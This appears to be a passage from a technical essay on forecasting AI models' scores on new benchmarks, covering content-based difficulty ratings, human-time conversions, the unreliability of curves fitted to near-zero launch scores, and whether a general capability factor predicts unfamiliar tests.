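| GPT-5.5 | No | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | No | 4.63 |

Without model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress, so its general intelligence gave it no advantage when it had only numbers to work with. Adding names lowered its error by 1.2 points, about a quarter. With names, it could use what it knew about each model's reputation and what each benchmark tests. It may also have recalled the score it was supposed to predict, if that score was on a leaderboard in its training data. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed.

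Scores on a new benchmark can't have been memorised because they don't exist yet, but knowledge of the models and an understanding of the tasks would still help to predict them. If the 1.2-point advantage came mostly from remembered scores, it would mostly disappear on a new benchmark. Park and colleagues had the same problem when they let GPT-5 use its own web search on older results. About 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers. With that tool the error fell only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points, which suggests that related literature helps only modestly when it doesn't contain the answer.

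Every prompt to GPT-5.5 also included five scores from the target benchmark. Its result therefore shows what a language model can add when a benchmark already has some scores. For a benchmark with no scores, the 15-point error is the better guide.

### Finding similar tests from their questions

When a new benchmark has no scores yet, a forecaster could use results from similar benchmarks. Identifying those benchmarks from scores takes time, but the text of the questions is available immediately and could be used instead.

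Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, measured how much benchmarks overlap using only their contents. An embedding model turns each question, together with its answer or scoring data, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let $w_{ij}$ be the similarity between questions $i$ and $j$, with negative values set to zero. The value of a set of questions $A$ is then

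$$f(A) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

The sum runs over the questions of all the benchmarks, and each one contributes its similarity to the closest question in $A$. A set has a high value if every question has something similar in it. The overlap between benchmarks $b$ and $b'$, with question sets $A_b$ and $A_{b'}$, is

$$M_{bb'} = \frac{f(A_b) + f(A_{b'}) - f(A_b \cup A_{b'})}{\min\big(f(A_b),\, f(A_{b'})\big)}$$

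It is 1 when adding the less valuable benchmark to the other one gains nothing, and 0 when the two cover entirely separate ground.

Yao and colleagues applied this method to 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 questions. They ranked the benchmarks by repeatedly choosing the one that added the most to those already chosen. MMLU came first, and MMLU-Pro came 25th because MMLU already covered its subjects. Similarly, the 2025 edition of the mathematics contest AIME came eighth and the 2024 edition came 34th. The method can detect near-duplicates without using any scores.

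They wanted to choose a small set of questions for testing and didn't use the overlaps to forecast scores. Similar subjects don't imply similar difficulty. MMLU and MMLU-Pro overlap heavily, yet MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. Park and colleagues did only slightly better than guessing the average when they predicted scores from embeddings of the descriptions. Their errors with two standard statistical methods were 21.2 and 21.4 points, compared with 23.0 for the average. Text similarity could help a forecaster choose which older benchmarks to compare with a new one, and so perhaps guess its loadings, but estimating its level requires other information.

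### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, a system for rating questions, is a more direct attempt to measure difficulty from content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's beliefs. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the task is and how much time it would take a fully competent person. A written guide defines levels from 0 to 5 or more for each demand, with three example questions per level. A 19th number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

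The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the level the people agreed on. They then ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model they trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly.

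The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the ratings-based method scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Ratings on general scales apparently carry over to new tests better than patterns in the wording do.

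The figure for unseen benchmarks is the relevant one for a forecaster. In an article for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks with about 88% accuracy, but that number closely matches the AUROCs for these models on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On unseen benchmarks, predictions worsened most for reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues say this is because twenty benchmarks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, and because few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. Both problems would be worse for a new frontier benchmark, which often combines demands in a new way and is harder than any earlier benchmark.

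AUROC measures how well a method sorts questions, whereas a benchmark score is an average over them. A method could sort the questions perfectly and still predict 60% when the true score is 30%. Predicting the average correctly requires accurate probabilities, and the results on this were encouraging. On unseen benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.01 for familiar tasks. The typical error on a single benchmark's score could still be larger than four points, because among questions with similar predicted probabilities, overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another in that average.

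The ratings could also help forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. This measure doesn't depend on which other models are in the data, whereas a capability factor can shift whenever new models enter the matrix. A forecaster could in principle project each ability forward and compare it with the demands of the new test. However, this would require projecting 18 trends instead of one, and the study's newest models date from the time of OpenAI's o1. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and this first version of the ratings covers only text.

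### A contest with unseen benchmarks

AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* sets out the rules of a contest, organised at Stanford University, that comes closer to the situation on release day. Competitors submit a program that estimates the probability that an AI system answers a particular question correctly. All the test questions come from benchmarks that the organisers kept out of the training data. The program receives the question's text and information about the system, including its name, release date, reasoning setting and the software that connects it to its tools. The same model with different software counts as a different system, so competitors must account for elicitation. They can't use web search during scoring.

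The organisers score every program six times, after revealing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results on the benchmark. They use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The final score is a weighted average, with the first and last scores weighted a tenth each and the four in between a fifth each.

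The score with no revealed results most directly measures how well a program judges a test from its content, because the program has no other information about the test. That score counts for so little that a program could win by learning quickly from a few results, even if its first guess was poor.

Brier scores also need a baseline. For a system that answers 20% of the questions correctly, predicting 20% every time gives a Brier score of 0.16 without distinguishing between questions. A low Brier score on a very hard benchmark may therefore reflect little more than knowledge that the benchmark is hard, although this is exactly what a forecaster needs to know. The contest involves existing systems, so it tests predictions of the empty column for a new benchmark but not projections to future models.

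### From hours of work to a difficulty

A judgement about content is most useful to a forecaster if it can be placed on the same scale as the models' capabilities. The time that tasks take people offers one way to do this. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation between a model's capability $C$ and its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time:

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C \,-\, 4.58}$$

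If all the tasks in a new benchmark take people $t$ minutes, a model whose time horizon is $t$ should score about 50%, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty $D$. Solving for it gives

$$D = \frac{\ln t + 4.58}{3.69}$$

For tasks that take eight hours, $t$ is 480 and $D$ is about 2.9. The table applies the formula to other lengths and compares the results with the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated. The last two rows use their trend of 0.55 units a year.

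| Time for a person | Difficulty | Where a model would score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.98 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (1.97) |
| 1 hour | 2.35 | slightly above o3-mini (2.29) |
| 3 hours | 2.65 | GPT-5 (2.65) |
| 8 hours | 2.91 | about 6 months of progress after GPT-5 |
| 40 hours | 3.35 | about 15 months of progress after GPT-5 |

The estimate of human time can be rough, because doubling it raises the difficulty by only 0.19, or about four months of progress. A forecaster who can tell an hour's work from a week's can therefore get a usable difficulty estimate before any model has taken the test. The range of times also gives some idea of the slope. If tasks take from one hour to 40, their difficulties span a whole unit of capability, so scores would rise gradually. A language model could supply the time estimate, since Zhou and colleagues' ratings include human time, though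 they didn't test this use.

All of this assumes that new tasks are as hard for models as software tasks that take people equally long. That assumption can fail badly, as it did on OSWorld. By the formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could complete half of all software tasks that take a person 15 minutes. An OSWorld task such as adding page numbers to a document should take a person a few minutes at most, so a forecast based on human time alone would have been well over half. The best score at the end of 2024 was 24.5%. The need for vision, which pessimists in the AI Digest survey pointed to, may explain the low score, though they overestimated how long it would hold models back.

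Human time can also overstate how hard a task is for a model. A task may take a person hours because it involves a lot of reading, which a model does in seconds, or because it consists of many easy parts. The ADeLe Team found human time very predictive but argues that one dimension isn't enough and that including a task's other demands improves predictions substantially. A forecaster could use those demands to adjust a difficulty estimate based on human time, for example by raising it for a test that requires spatial reasoning, but no one has yet measured how large such adjustments should be.

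## What a few scores near zero can reveal

Designers usually make a new benchmark too hard for current models, because a test that models already pass soon stops showing which is better. The first scores therefore fall on the flat part of the capability curve, where a large difference in ability changes the score by only a point or two. A statistical forecaster can still fit a curve to these scores, but defenders of difficulty judgements think the scores contain too little information and that forecasters have to look at the questions.

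### Three more correct answers

Suppose a new test has 300 questions, and its makers run GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues estimate the capabilities of these models at 1.77 and 1.97. GPT-4o scores 1% and Claude 2%, which are logits of −4.60 and −3.89. The slope is then 0.70/0.20, or about 3.5, and the difficulty is 3.08. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the curve gives

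$$\sigma\big(3.5 \times (2.65 - 3.08)\big) \approx 18\%$$

If Claude had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 5.6, the difficulty would be 2.59, and the forecast for GPT-5 would be 58%. The whole difference comes from Claude answering nine questions correctly instead of six.

Chance can easily produce three extra correct answers. On 300 questions, a model with a true score of 2% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/300}$, or 0.8 points, and would score 3% or more about 15% of the time. If two models have true scores of 1% and 2% and their errors are independent, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about one time in five. When that happens, the fitted curve is flat or slopes downwards and predicts that GPT-5 will do no better than the launch models.

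The standard error of a logit is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $p$ the true score. With 300 questions, it is 0.58 at a true score of 1%, 0.41 at 2% and 0.12 at 50%. So 300 questions at 2% give about as precise an estimate of the logit as 24 questions at 50%. In the example, the slope of 3.5 has a standard error of 3.6, and the 90% range for GPT-5's score runs from 0.3% to 95%. On an easier test with the same slope, where the two launch models scored 40% and 57%, the range would be 83% to 98%.

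The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* treats a score as a measurement of capability with an error bar that widens towards both ends of the curve. By its estimate, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 5% would be as imprecise as one of 95%. (The calculation assumes that models scatter equally around all parts of the curve. In practice they scatter less near the ends, so it exaggerates the contrast.)

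Epoch AI avoids such scores when it estimates a model's ability in a single field, like mathematics, by requiring scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, so neither launch result in the example would count. Ho and colleagues also kept only scores in that range in the simulations they used to test whether their method detects accelerations, so those simulations don't show how well it works with a test that nearly every model fails.

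### Many curves fit the same scores

The two launch results determine the general level of the curve fairly well. The average capability is 1.87 and the average logit is −4.24, so any slope $\alpha$ and difficulty $D$ that satisfy

$$\alpha\,(D - 1.87) = 4.24$$

give the right level. A test with a shallow slope and a very high difficulty looks almost the same at launch as one with a steep slope and a moderate difficulty.

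| Slope | Difficulty | Fitted launch scores | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.11 | 1.3% and 1.6% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 1.2% and 1.7% | 6% |
| 3.5 | 3.08 | 1.0% and 2.0% | 18% |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.8% and 2.5% | 61% |

All four curves match the launch scores to within 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error of Claude's score.

The prediction also depends on the shape of the curve. When the launch scores are 1% and 2%, the logistic curve predicts 18% for GPT-5, while the straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicts 5%. When the launch scores are 1% and 3%, the predictions are 58% and 10%, even though the two shapes fitted existing scores equally well. A probit curve, which uses the normal distribution and looks nearly identical to the logistic curve in the middle, predicts 13% in the first case and 36% in the second. Costa considers logit and probit both natural choices for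 scores with limits and neither uniquely correct. Launch scores near zero can't show which shape is right, because the shapes differ mainly in how they rise from zero.

### How the penalty fills the gap

When several curves fit the scores about equally well, the penalty on large values determines which one the method of Ho and colleagues selects. A curve that predicted 0% for both launch models would add only $0.01^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0005$ to the sum of squared errors. A single ten-point miss on another benchmark adds 0.01, twenty times as much. Even a weak penalty can therefore affect the fitted slope more than the launch scores do.

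The usual penalty pulls every parameter towards zero. Suppose the scores determine only the level of the curve, and the penalty then selects the slope and difficulty with the smallest $\alpha^2 + D^2$. The slope is 2.5, the difficulty is 3.6 and the forecast for GPT-5 is 9%. If the penalty instead pulls the slope towards 1, where Ho and colleagues start their fit, the forecast is 11%. Either way, an assumption unrelated to the new test lowers the forecast by more than a third from the original 18%.

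If the fitted slope is too low, the fitted difficulty will be too high, because $D = 1.87 + 4.24/\alpha$. Forecasts will also be too low for every model well above the launch group. If the true slope were 6 but the penalty led to a fitted slope of 2.5, the fitted difficulty would be 3.6 instead of 2.6, and the forecast for GPT-5 would be 9% instead of 61%.

Ho and colleagues think their own results contain this kind of error, with the difficulties of the newest benchmarks "somewhat overestimated". They compare the problem to David Owen's 2024 observation that performance is especially hard to forecast before models reach the steep part of the curve.

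Lucky guesses can push the forecast in the same direction. If a model with no relevant ability would still get 0.5% of the questions right, the launch models really solved only about 0.5% and 1.5%. Their success rate then tripled instead of doubling, and a curve with a floor of 0.5% gives 40% for GPT-5. Question selection can have a similar effect. Some designers discard questions that current models answer correctly, which lowers those models' scores below what their general ability would suggest. A later model that fails on different questions doesn't have this handicap.

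A forecaster using a method like that of Ho and colleagues should expect forecasts for tests with near-zero launch scores to be too low more often than too high, though this bias isn't certain for any particular test. A test with a very wide range of difficulty could have a true slope below the one that the penalty pulls estimates towards, and its forecast would then be too high. Without a penalty, noise in two launch scores can move the forecast far in either direction.

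### What better evidence would cost

The table compares several ways of improving the 18% forecast for GPT-5. The ranges assume the logistic curve is exactly right. They include only sampling error and, in the second row, uncertainty about the borrowed slope.

| Evidence | 90% range for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Two launch models, one run each | 0.3% to 95% |
| The same, with a slope of 3.5 ± 1 borrowed from similar tests | 6% to 45% |
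| The same two models, ten runs each | 5% to 47% |
| Ten models with capabilities from 1.77 to 1.97 | 1% to 83% |
| The two launch models and a later one that scores 10% | 12% to 26% |

A slope borrowed from similar benchmarks acts as a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate that the launch results then adjust. In the example they hardly adjust it. The prior has a standard deviation of 1, while the launch results estimate the slope with a standard error of 3.6, so the prior gets about 93% of the weight in the combined estimate. A prior centred on 2 would give a forecast of 7%, and one centred on 5 would give 38%, so the forecast depends largely on which benchmarks are chosen as similar. Borrowing a slope is still better than using a penalty, because the forecaster chooses the assumption openly and can defend it.

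Forecasters also can't easily check whether a borrowed slope suits the new test. Costa compared pairs of related tests that had six or seven models in common, and calculated that with so few models, only slope differences of at least around 25% could be reliably detected. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, though fewer might be enough if testers chose models across the whole range of scores. In the example, a slope 25% too low or too high changes the forecast to 10% or 31%, respectively.

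Epoch AI now fits its index with Bayesian methods, according to its *Methodology*. These methods can show how uncertain a slope is, but they don't remove that uncertainty, and more elaborate versions may have several solutions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes a version with four abilities instead of one. Four of its ten runs settled on an alternative solution, which shifted by months to years the dates when models would reach human levels.

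Repeated runs reduce the random error in each score, but in the example they take ten times as much computing. They improve the slope estimate more than testing eight more models of similar strength would, because its precision depends mainly on how precisely the scores at the two ends are measured and how far apart the models are in strength.

Results for individual questions are not always available, and they contain limited information when nearly every answer is wrong. If no model solves a question, the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit, because a question slightly too hard for every model tested produces the same results as an impossible one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information from many questions collapses in a neural version of item response theory, most severely for the weakest and strongest models.

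Partial credit can move scores away from zero. Suppose each task has ten equally hard, independent steps, all of which a model must get right. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time completes 1.3% of the tasks, and one that gets 70% right completes 2.8%. The step scores are in the middle of the scale, where testers can measure them well. But someone has to define and grade the steps, and the forecaster has to convert step scores back into completed tasks. If a model always passes nine steps and passes the tenth only 2% of the time, its step score is 90.2%. A forecaster who assumed the steps were equally hard and independent would predict that it completes 36% of the tasks, but it completes only 2%.

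An easier subset of the questions is of limited use because it raises the scores without adding any correct answers. Suppose all the correct answers in the example came from the 60 easiest questions. The launch models would score 5% and 10% on that subset, still based on three and six correct answers. A curve through these scores predicts that GPT-5 will solve 58% of the subset, or 12% of the whole test, but it gives no information about the other 240 questions.

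Designers could add easier questions to make launch scores more informative, but this costs money, and the forecaster still has to extrapolate from the easy questions to the hard ones. A benchmark may also have few questions at some levels of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that a model can improve substantially at such a level while its score barely changes, and finds these gaps in many existing benchmarks.

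### Waiting for a score above 10%

A score of 10% helps far more than another score of 2%, because it is more precise and further along the capability scale. In the example, a model would need a capability of about 2.45 to score 10%. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, models would reach that level ten or eleven months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5's level only four or five months later. By the time the curve is usable, most of the period the forecaster wanted to predict has passed.

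Real scores are also less orderly than the example. Epoch AI lists FrontierMath scores of 1% and 2% for the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A curve through these two scores, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues later estimated for the two versions, gives 29% for GPT-5, which scored 27% at its high reasoning setting. The forecast was close by luck, because Epoch AI's figures are rounded to whole percentages and the unrounded scores could have given any forecast from about 2% to 96%.

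By the end of January 2025, o1 had scored 9% and o3-mini 11%, but o1-mini had scored only 1% despite an estimated capability of 2.16. A straight line through the logits of all five scores predicts 27% for GPT-5, which matches its actual score, but the line's 90% range is still 2% to 87%. Leaving out o1-mini would have raised the forecast to 41%. The capability estimates also benefit from hindsight because the fit that produced them included later results.

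No published study seems to have measured how forecasts of later frontier scores improve as results accumulate from a test's launch. The closest evidence comes from established benchmarks, where Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions get worse when most of a benchmark's known scores are removed. Those scores, however, came from models of very different strengths. An error measured in points can also look misleadingly small when scores are near zero. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on the document-reading benchmark OmniDocBench 1.5 from the most closely correlated other benchmark, the median error was 2.4 points, but the median percentage error was 132%. Near zero, an error of 2.4 points can be the difference between a test that models will soon solve and one they won't solve for years.

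### Whether judging the questions avoids the floor

Difficulty judgements don't depend on launch scores the way a fitted curve does, and some evidence suggests that question content helps prediction where answers are missing. *Beyond Scores* (2026) predicted which unseen mathematics questions a model would answer correctly from detailed profiles of the abilities the questions require. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.81 across tests, while standard item response theory did no better than chance. These results don't show that the profiles work on questions that nearly all models fail.

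A forecaster can also combine the launch results with a judgment of the tasks' difficulty, because fixing $D$ in the equation above determines the slope. By the last section's conversion from human working time, tasks that take a person three hours have a difficulty of 2.65, which implies a slope of 5.4 and a score of 50% for GPT-5. The implied score falls to 26% for eight-hour tasks and 12% for 40-hour tasks. If human time is a good guide to difficulty for models, a forecaster who is confident that the tasks take between three and 40 hours can therefore narrow the range from 0.3%–95% to 12%–50%.

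The launch scores can rule out judgements that are too optimistic. If the tasks were about as hard as software tasks that take a person 15 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score about 50%. A score of 2% shows that the tasks are much harder for models than that, though not how much harder.

*BRIDGE* (2026) supports the link between human time and difficulty for models, but it works in the opposite direction, estimating each task's difficulty from models' results and converting that into human working time. By this measure, leading models from 2025 completed half of the tasks that would take people 1 to 2.5 hours. But for a task that no model can do, the method has the same problem as any fitted curve, so a forecaster with a new benchmark needs time estimates from people.

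Many difficulty judgements only hide the floor problem. A forecaster might see launch scores of 1% and 2%, conclude that the test is very hard, and predict 10% for next year. This forecaster has used the same weak evidence as the fitted curve, without calculating how weak it is. In the example, a forecast of 30% for GPT-5 implies a slope of about 4.4 and a difficulty of about 2.8, even if the forecaster considered neither. Asking forecasters to estimate slope and difficulty separately, with ranges, would show how much of the forecast is based on the content of the questions.

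## Whether a new test measures what the old tests measured

A factor forecast predicts a higher score next year because next year's models will probably be better at the old tests. That is a reason to expect progress on a new test only if the new test draws on the same abilities. The old tests correlate strongly with each other, but whether a new one will behave like them depends on why they correlate.

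### One ability, or many that improve together

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who identified the "Claudiness" component, considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what he calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at the same time.

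The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. It is hard to tell from existing scores which case applies now, because benchmarks would correlate under either explanation. Zhu makes the same point about the uniformly positive correlations in his data.

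The explanations make different predictions about an unusual test. Suppose someone publishes a benchmark on reading knitting patterns, which no developer has trained for. If the general factor reflects one ability, scores should rise with it from the start, and the forecaster needs only the test's difficulty and slope. If it reflects many, scores may hardly move until a developer decides to work on knitting patterns, and then rise quickly. The timing would depend on commercial interest and perhaps on how much attention the benchmark attracts, and the score matrix contains no information about either.

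Differences between models' launch scores may well reflect both general ability and extra training on this kind of task, and launch results don't show how much each contributed. In the earlier example, models with index values of 150 and 160 scored 10% and 35%, which gave a forecast of 83% for a model at 174. Suppose each factor accounted for half of the gap between the launch models, in logits. The forecast then falls to 62% if developers do no more of that training, and rises to 94% if they do it at twice the pace.

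Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence that models have many separate abilities, since skill at agentic coding apparently didn't carry over to mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. This data includes simulated work for particular industries, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Developers would have less reason to pay for it if ability carried over freely from one task to another. But he admits that what models learn from this data might still carry over very well to other tasks.

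Unequal preparation also seems to explain some of the disagreement between existing benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that even benchmarks of similar skills give contradictory rankings of models. When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing, the rankings agreed better. This suggests that results on different benchmarks depend more on a shared underlying ability than published scores show. The finding doesn't help forecasters much, though, because they have to predict published scores, which reflect whatever preparation each developer chose.

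### New tests are not a random sample

Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen in training and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. Choosing one fairly is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that tests on which leading models do badly get more attention than others.

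A test that ranks models exactly as older tests do makes a weak paper, so benchmark authors look for tasks that expose something new. Readers hear only about the tests where they succeed.

This selection can bias a forecast in either direction. Some low launch scores will come from weaknesses that later models don't share, and then scores will rise faster than the curve. Suppose a team drafts five equally hard tests and publishes the one with the lowest launch scores. If such temporary weaknesses make scores on each draft vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the launch scores on the published test will be about 0.5 logits too low on average, and a forecast of 83% should have been 89%.

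The opposite error could be larger. Test designers who look for weaknesses that have persisted through several generations of models will tend to find tasks on which general progress has helped little. Scores on such a test respond weakly to the general factor, so a slope taken from ordinary benchmarks will be too steep. A forecaster can't tell from low launch scores alone which kind of weakness caused them.

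Old benchmarks entered a score matrix only if enough models had scores on them. Of 14 candidates, Zhu dropped APEX-Agents, a test of agentic work, because only 26 models had scores on it. He also left MMMU-Pro, the only candidate that uses images, out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the number of models with complete results from 96 to at most 66. Both decisions are reasonable, but they remove benchmarks that resemble a new and unusual test.

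### Which developer does better than predicted

Ho and colleagues checked how closely a single capability number reproduces the scores on each benchmark. The average R squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical errors are about 11 and 9 points, respectively.

The fit is good for such a simple formula, but it overstates how well the formula would predict scores on a new test, because the researchers used the same scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Benchmarks with many scores probably also cover a wider range of models, which raises R squared even when the errors are no smaller.

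The largest errors show a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicts too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images. Even three factors per model don't capture all of the specialisation. On GDPval, the test of professional work, Zhu found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored much lower than predicted from their other results, while a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than a standard deviation higher than predicted.

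A modest amount of specialisation can ruin a forecast based on two launch results. Suppose that, on the same example benchmark, one developer's models perform as if their index values were four points higher and another's as if theirs were four points lower. That shift equals three to four months of progress.

| Weaker launch model (index 150) | Stronger launch model (index 160) | Launch scores | Forecast at 174 |
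|---|---|---|---|
| No specialisation | No specialisation | 10% and 35% | 83% |
| Suited to the test | Unsuited to it | 17% and 22% | 30% |
| Unsuited to the test | Suited to it | 5% and 50% | 98% |

Testing two models from the same developer would avoid this distortion of the slope, because the shift would affect both equally. But the forecast would then be more accurate for that developer's next model than for other developers' models. Benchmark makers who can run only four models at launch might therefore do well to test an older and a newer model from each of two developers.

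Similar subject matter doesn't guarantee that one test predicts another. Ho and colleagues report that SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's time horizons less accurately than always guessing the average would have (a negative R squared), although METR's tasks also involve a lot of software work. The combined capability number predicted the time horizons well. Few models had both results, so the comparison is fragile, but it is some evidence for the general factor.

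### Predicting a test that the factor has not seen

A better check is to leave a benchmark out, estimate capability factors from the others, and see how well they predict it. The comparison of one factor with three by Zhu did this, using a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under the same conditions. The leaderboard data cover 421 model configurations, of which 96 have scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu calls the four tests of professional and agentic work economic benchmarks.

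Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor. Removing a straight-line date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. By a rule Zhu set in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

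The prediction results led to a different conclusion. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks, the simplest predictor, explained 77% of the variance on the economic ones. With a linear method, replacing that average with three factors raised the figure to 81%. (The first factor explained only 11% by itself, probably because the analysis had divided general ability among three correlated factors.) Using three factors also improved predictions on seven of the eight other benchmarks. So the scores contain some information that a single number leaves out, but it isn't specific to economic tasks.

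Using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 with the linear method, but raised it by 0.23 with one method based on decision trees and by 0.18 with another. The tree methods were also less accurate than the linear method when they used only the average score, and 96 configurations are very few for such flexible methods. These increases in error are therefore weak evidence against there being several abilities. They are better evidence that extra factors can make predictions worse when data are scarce, as they usually are for a new benchmark.

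Zhu's exercise was also easier than predicting a new kind of test. When he left out one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. He didn't leave out all four together, which he acknowledges would be a stricter test. His methods could learn from the scores of about 77 configurations on the benchmark being predicted, whereas a forecaster on release day might have scores for five.

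Kearns came closer to the forecaster's problem by predicting the scores of the strongest models from those of weaker ones. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. For each subtask, he estimated five factors from the other 18 and fitted a linear function of those factors to the scores of the bottom 80% of models. He then used that function to predict the scores of the top 20%.

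Kearns compared three ways of summarising a model. The first, his own, estimates factors that depend partly on model size, and it allows for measurement error in the scores. The second uses principal components, as Ruan and colleagues do, and the third uses only the model's size. The table gives mean squared errors on a logit scale for the top 20% of models.

| Subtask left out | Kearns's factors | Principal components | Size only |
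|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Average of the other 17 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 2.08 |

Results on other subtasks clearly help, since predictions from either kind of factor had less than half the error of predictions from model size alone. Kearns's factors did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but 19 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time, and he also found no significant difference in his own test.

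The two bad cases matter more to a forecaster than the averages. On Temporal sequences, even the best method typically missed by 2.4 logits, which is the distance between 50% and 92%. On Web of lies, the line fitted the weaker models well, with an error of 0.48, but failed on the strongest. One would expect this if the weaker models were mostly guessing, because their scores would then contain almost no information about how steeply the curve would rise. Both subtasks come from the same collection as the 18 others and share much of their format, so a truly new benchmark could differ from the old ones much more.

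Kearns chose the top 20% of models by their scores on the subtask itself, so that group includes models that happened to do unusually well on it, and predictions for them will tend to be too low. This makes his split harsh in one respect, but someone forecasting a record faces a similar problem, since the record is also the highest of many scores.

When a single number misses too much, the obvious remedy is to estimate several abilities. The four-ability version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than the one-ability version. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human results in the same data, because people find many abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. Fitting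 four abilities also requires extra assumptions to reach a solution, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

Five launch results would be barely enough to estimate a new benchmark's four loadings and its difficulty. A description of the tasks could help predict which loadings are likely to be large before any scores are available.

### The sceptics' case

Someone can accept that old tests share a strong general factor and still distrust forecasts based on it. The objection is that prediction methods learn how existing models resemble each other, and next year's record-setting model won't resemble them closely. The main evidence is a study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested how well various methods estimate a model's full benchmark score from up to 50 of its answers. They had complete results for at least 84 models on each benchmark. One of the methods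 is a form of matrix completion that fills in a low-rank matrix of models and questions.

When the researchers divided the models at random, prediction worked well. The best method was one of the simplest. It picked questions at random and fit a regression from the answers to the full score. On average, its error was 37% lower than that of averaging a model's answers to the sampled questions.

Most methods lost their advantage over the simple average when the researchers fitted them to weaker models and applied them to the strongest ones. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, a regression fitted to models with less than 80% accuracy still helped with similar models, but its predictions got substantially worse for more accurate ones. In general, the less a model's answers resembled those of earlier models, the larger the prediction error.

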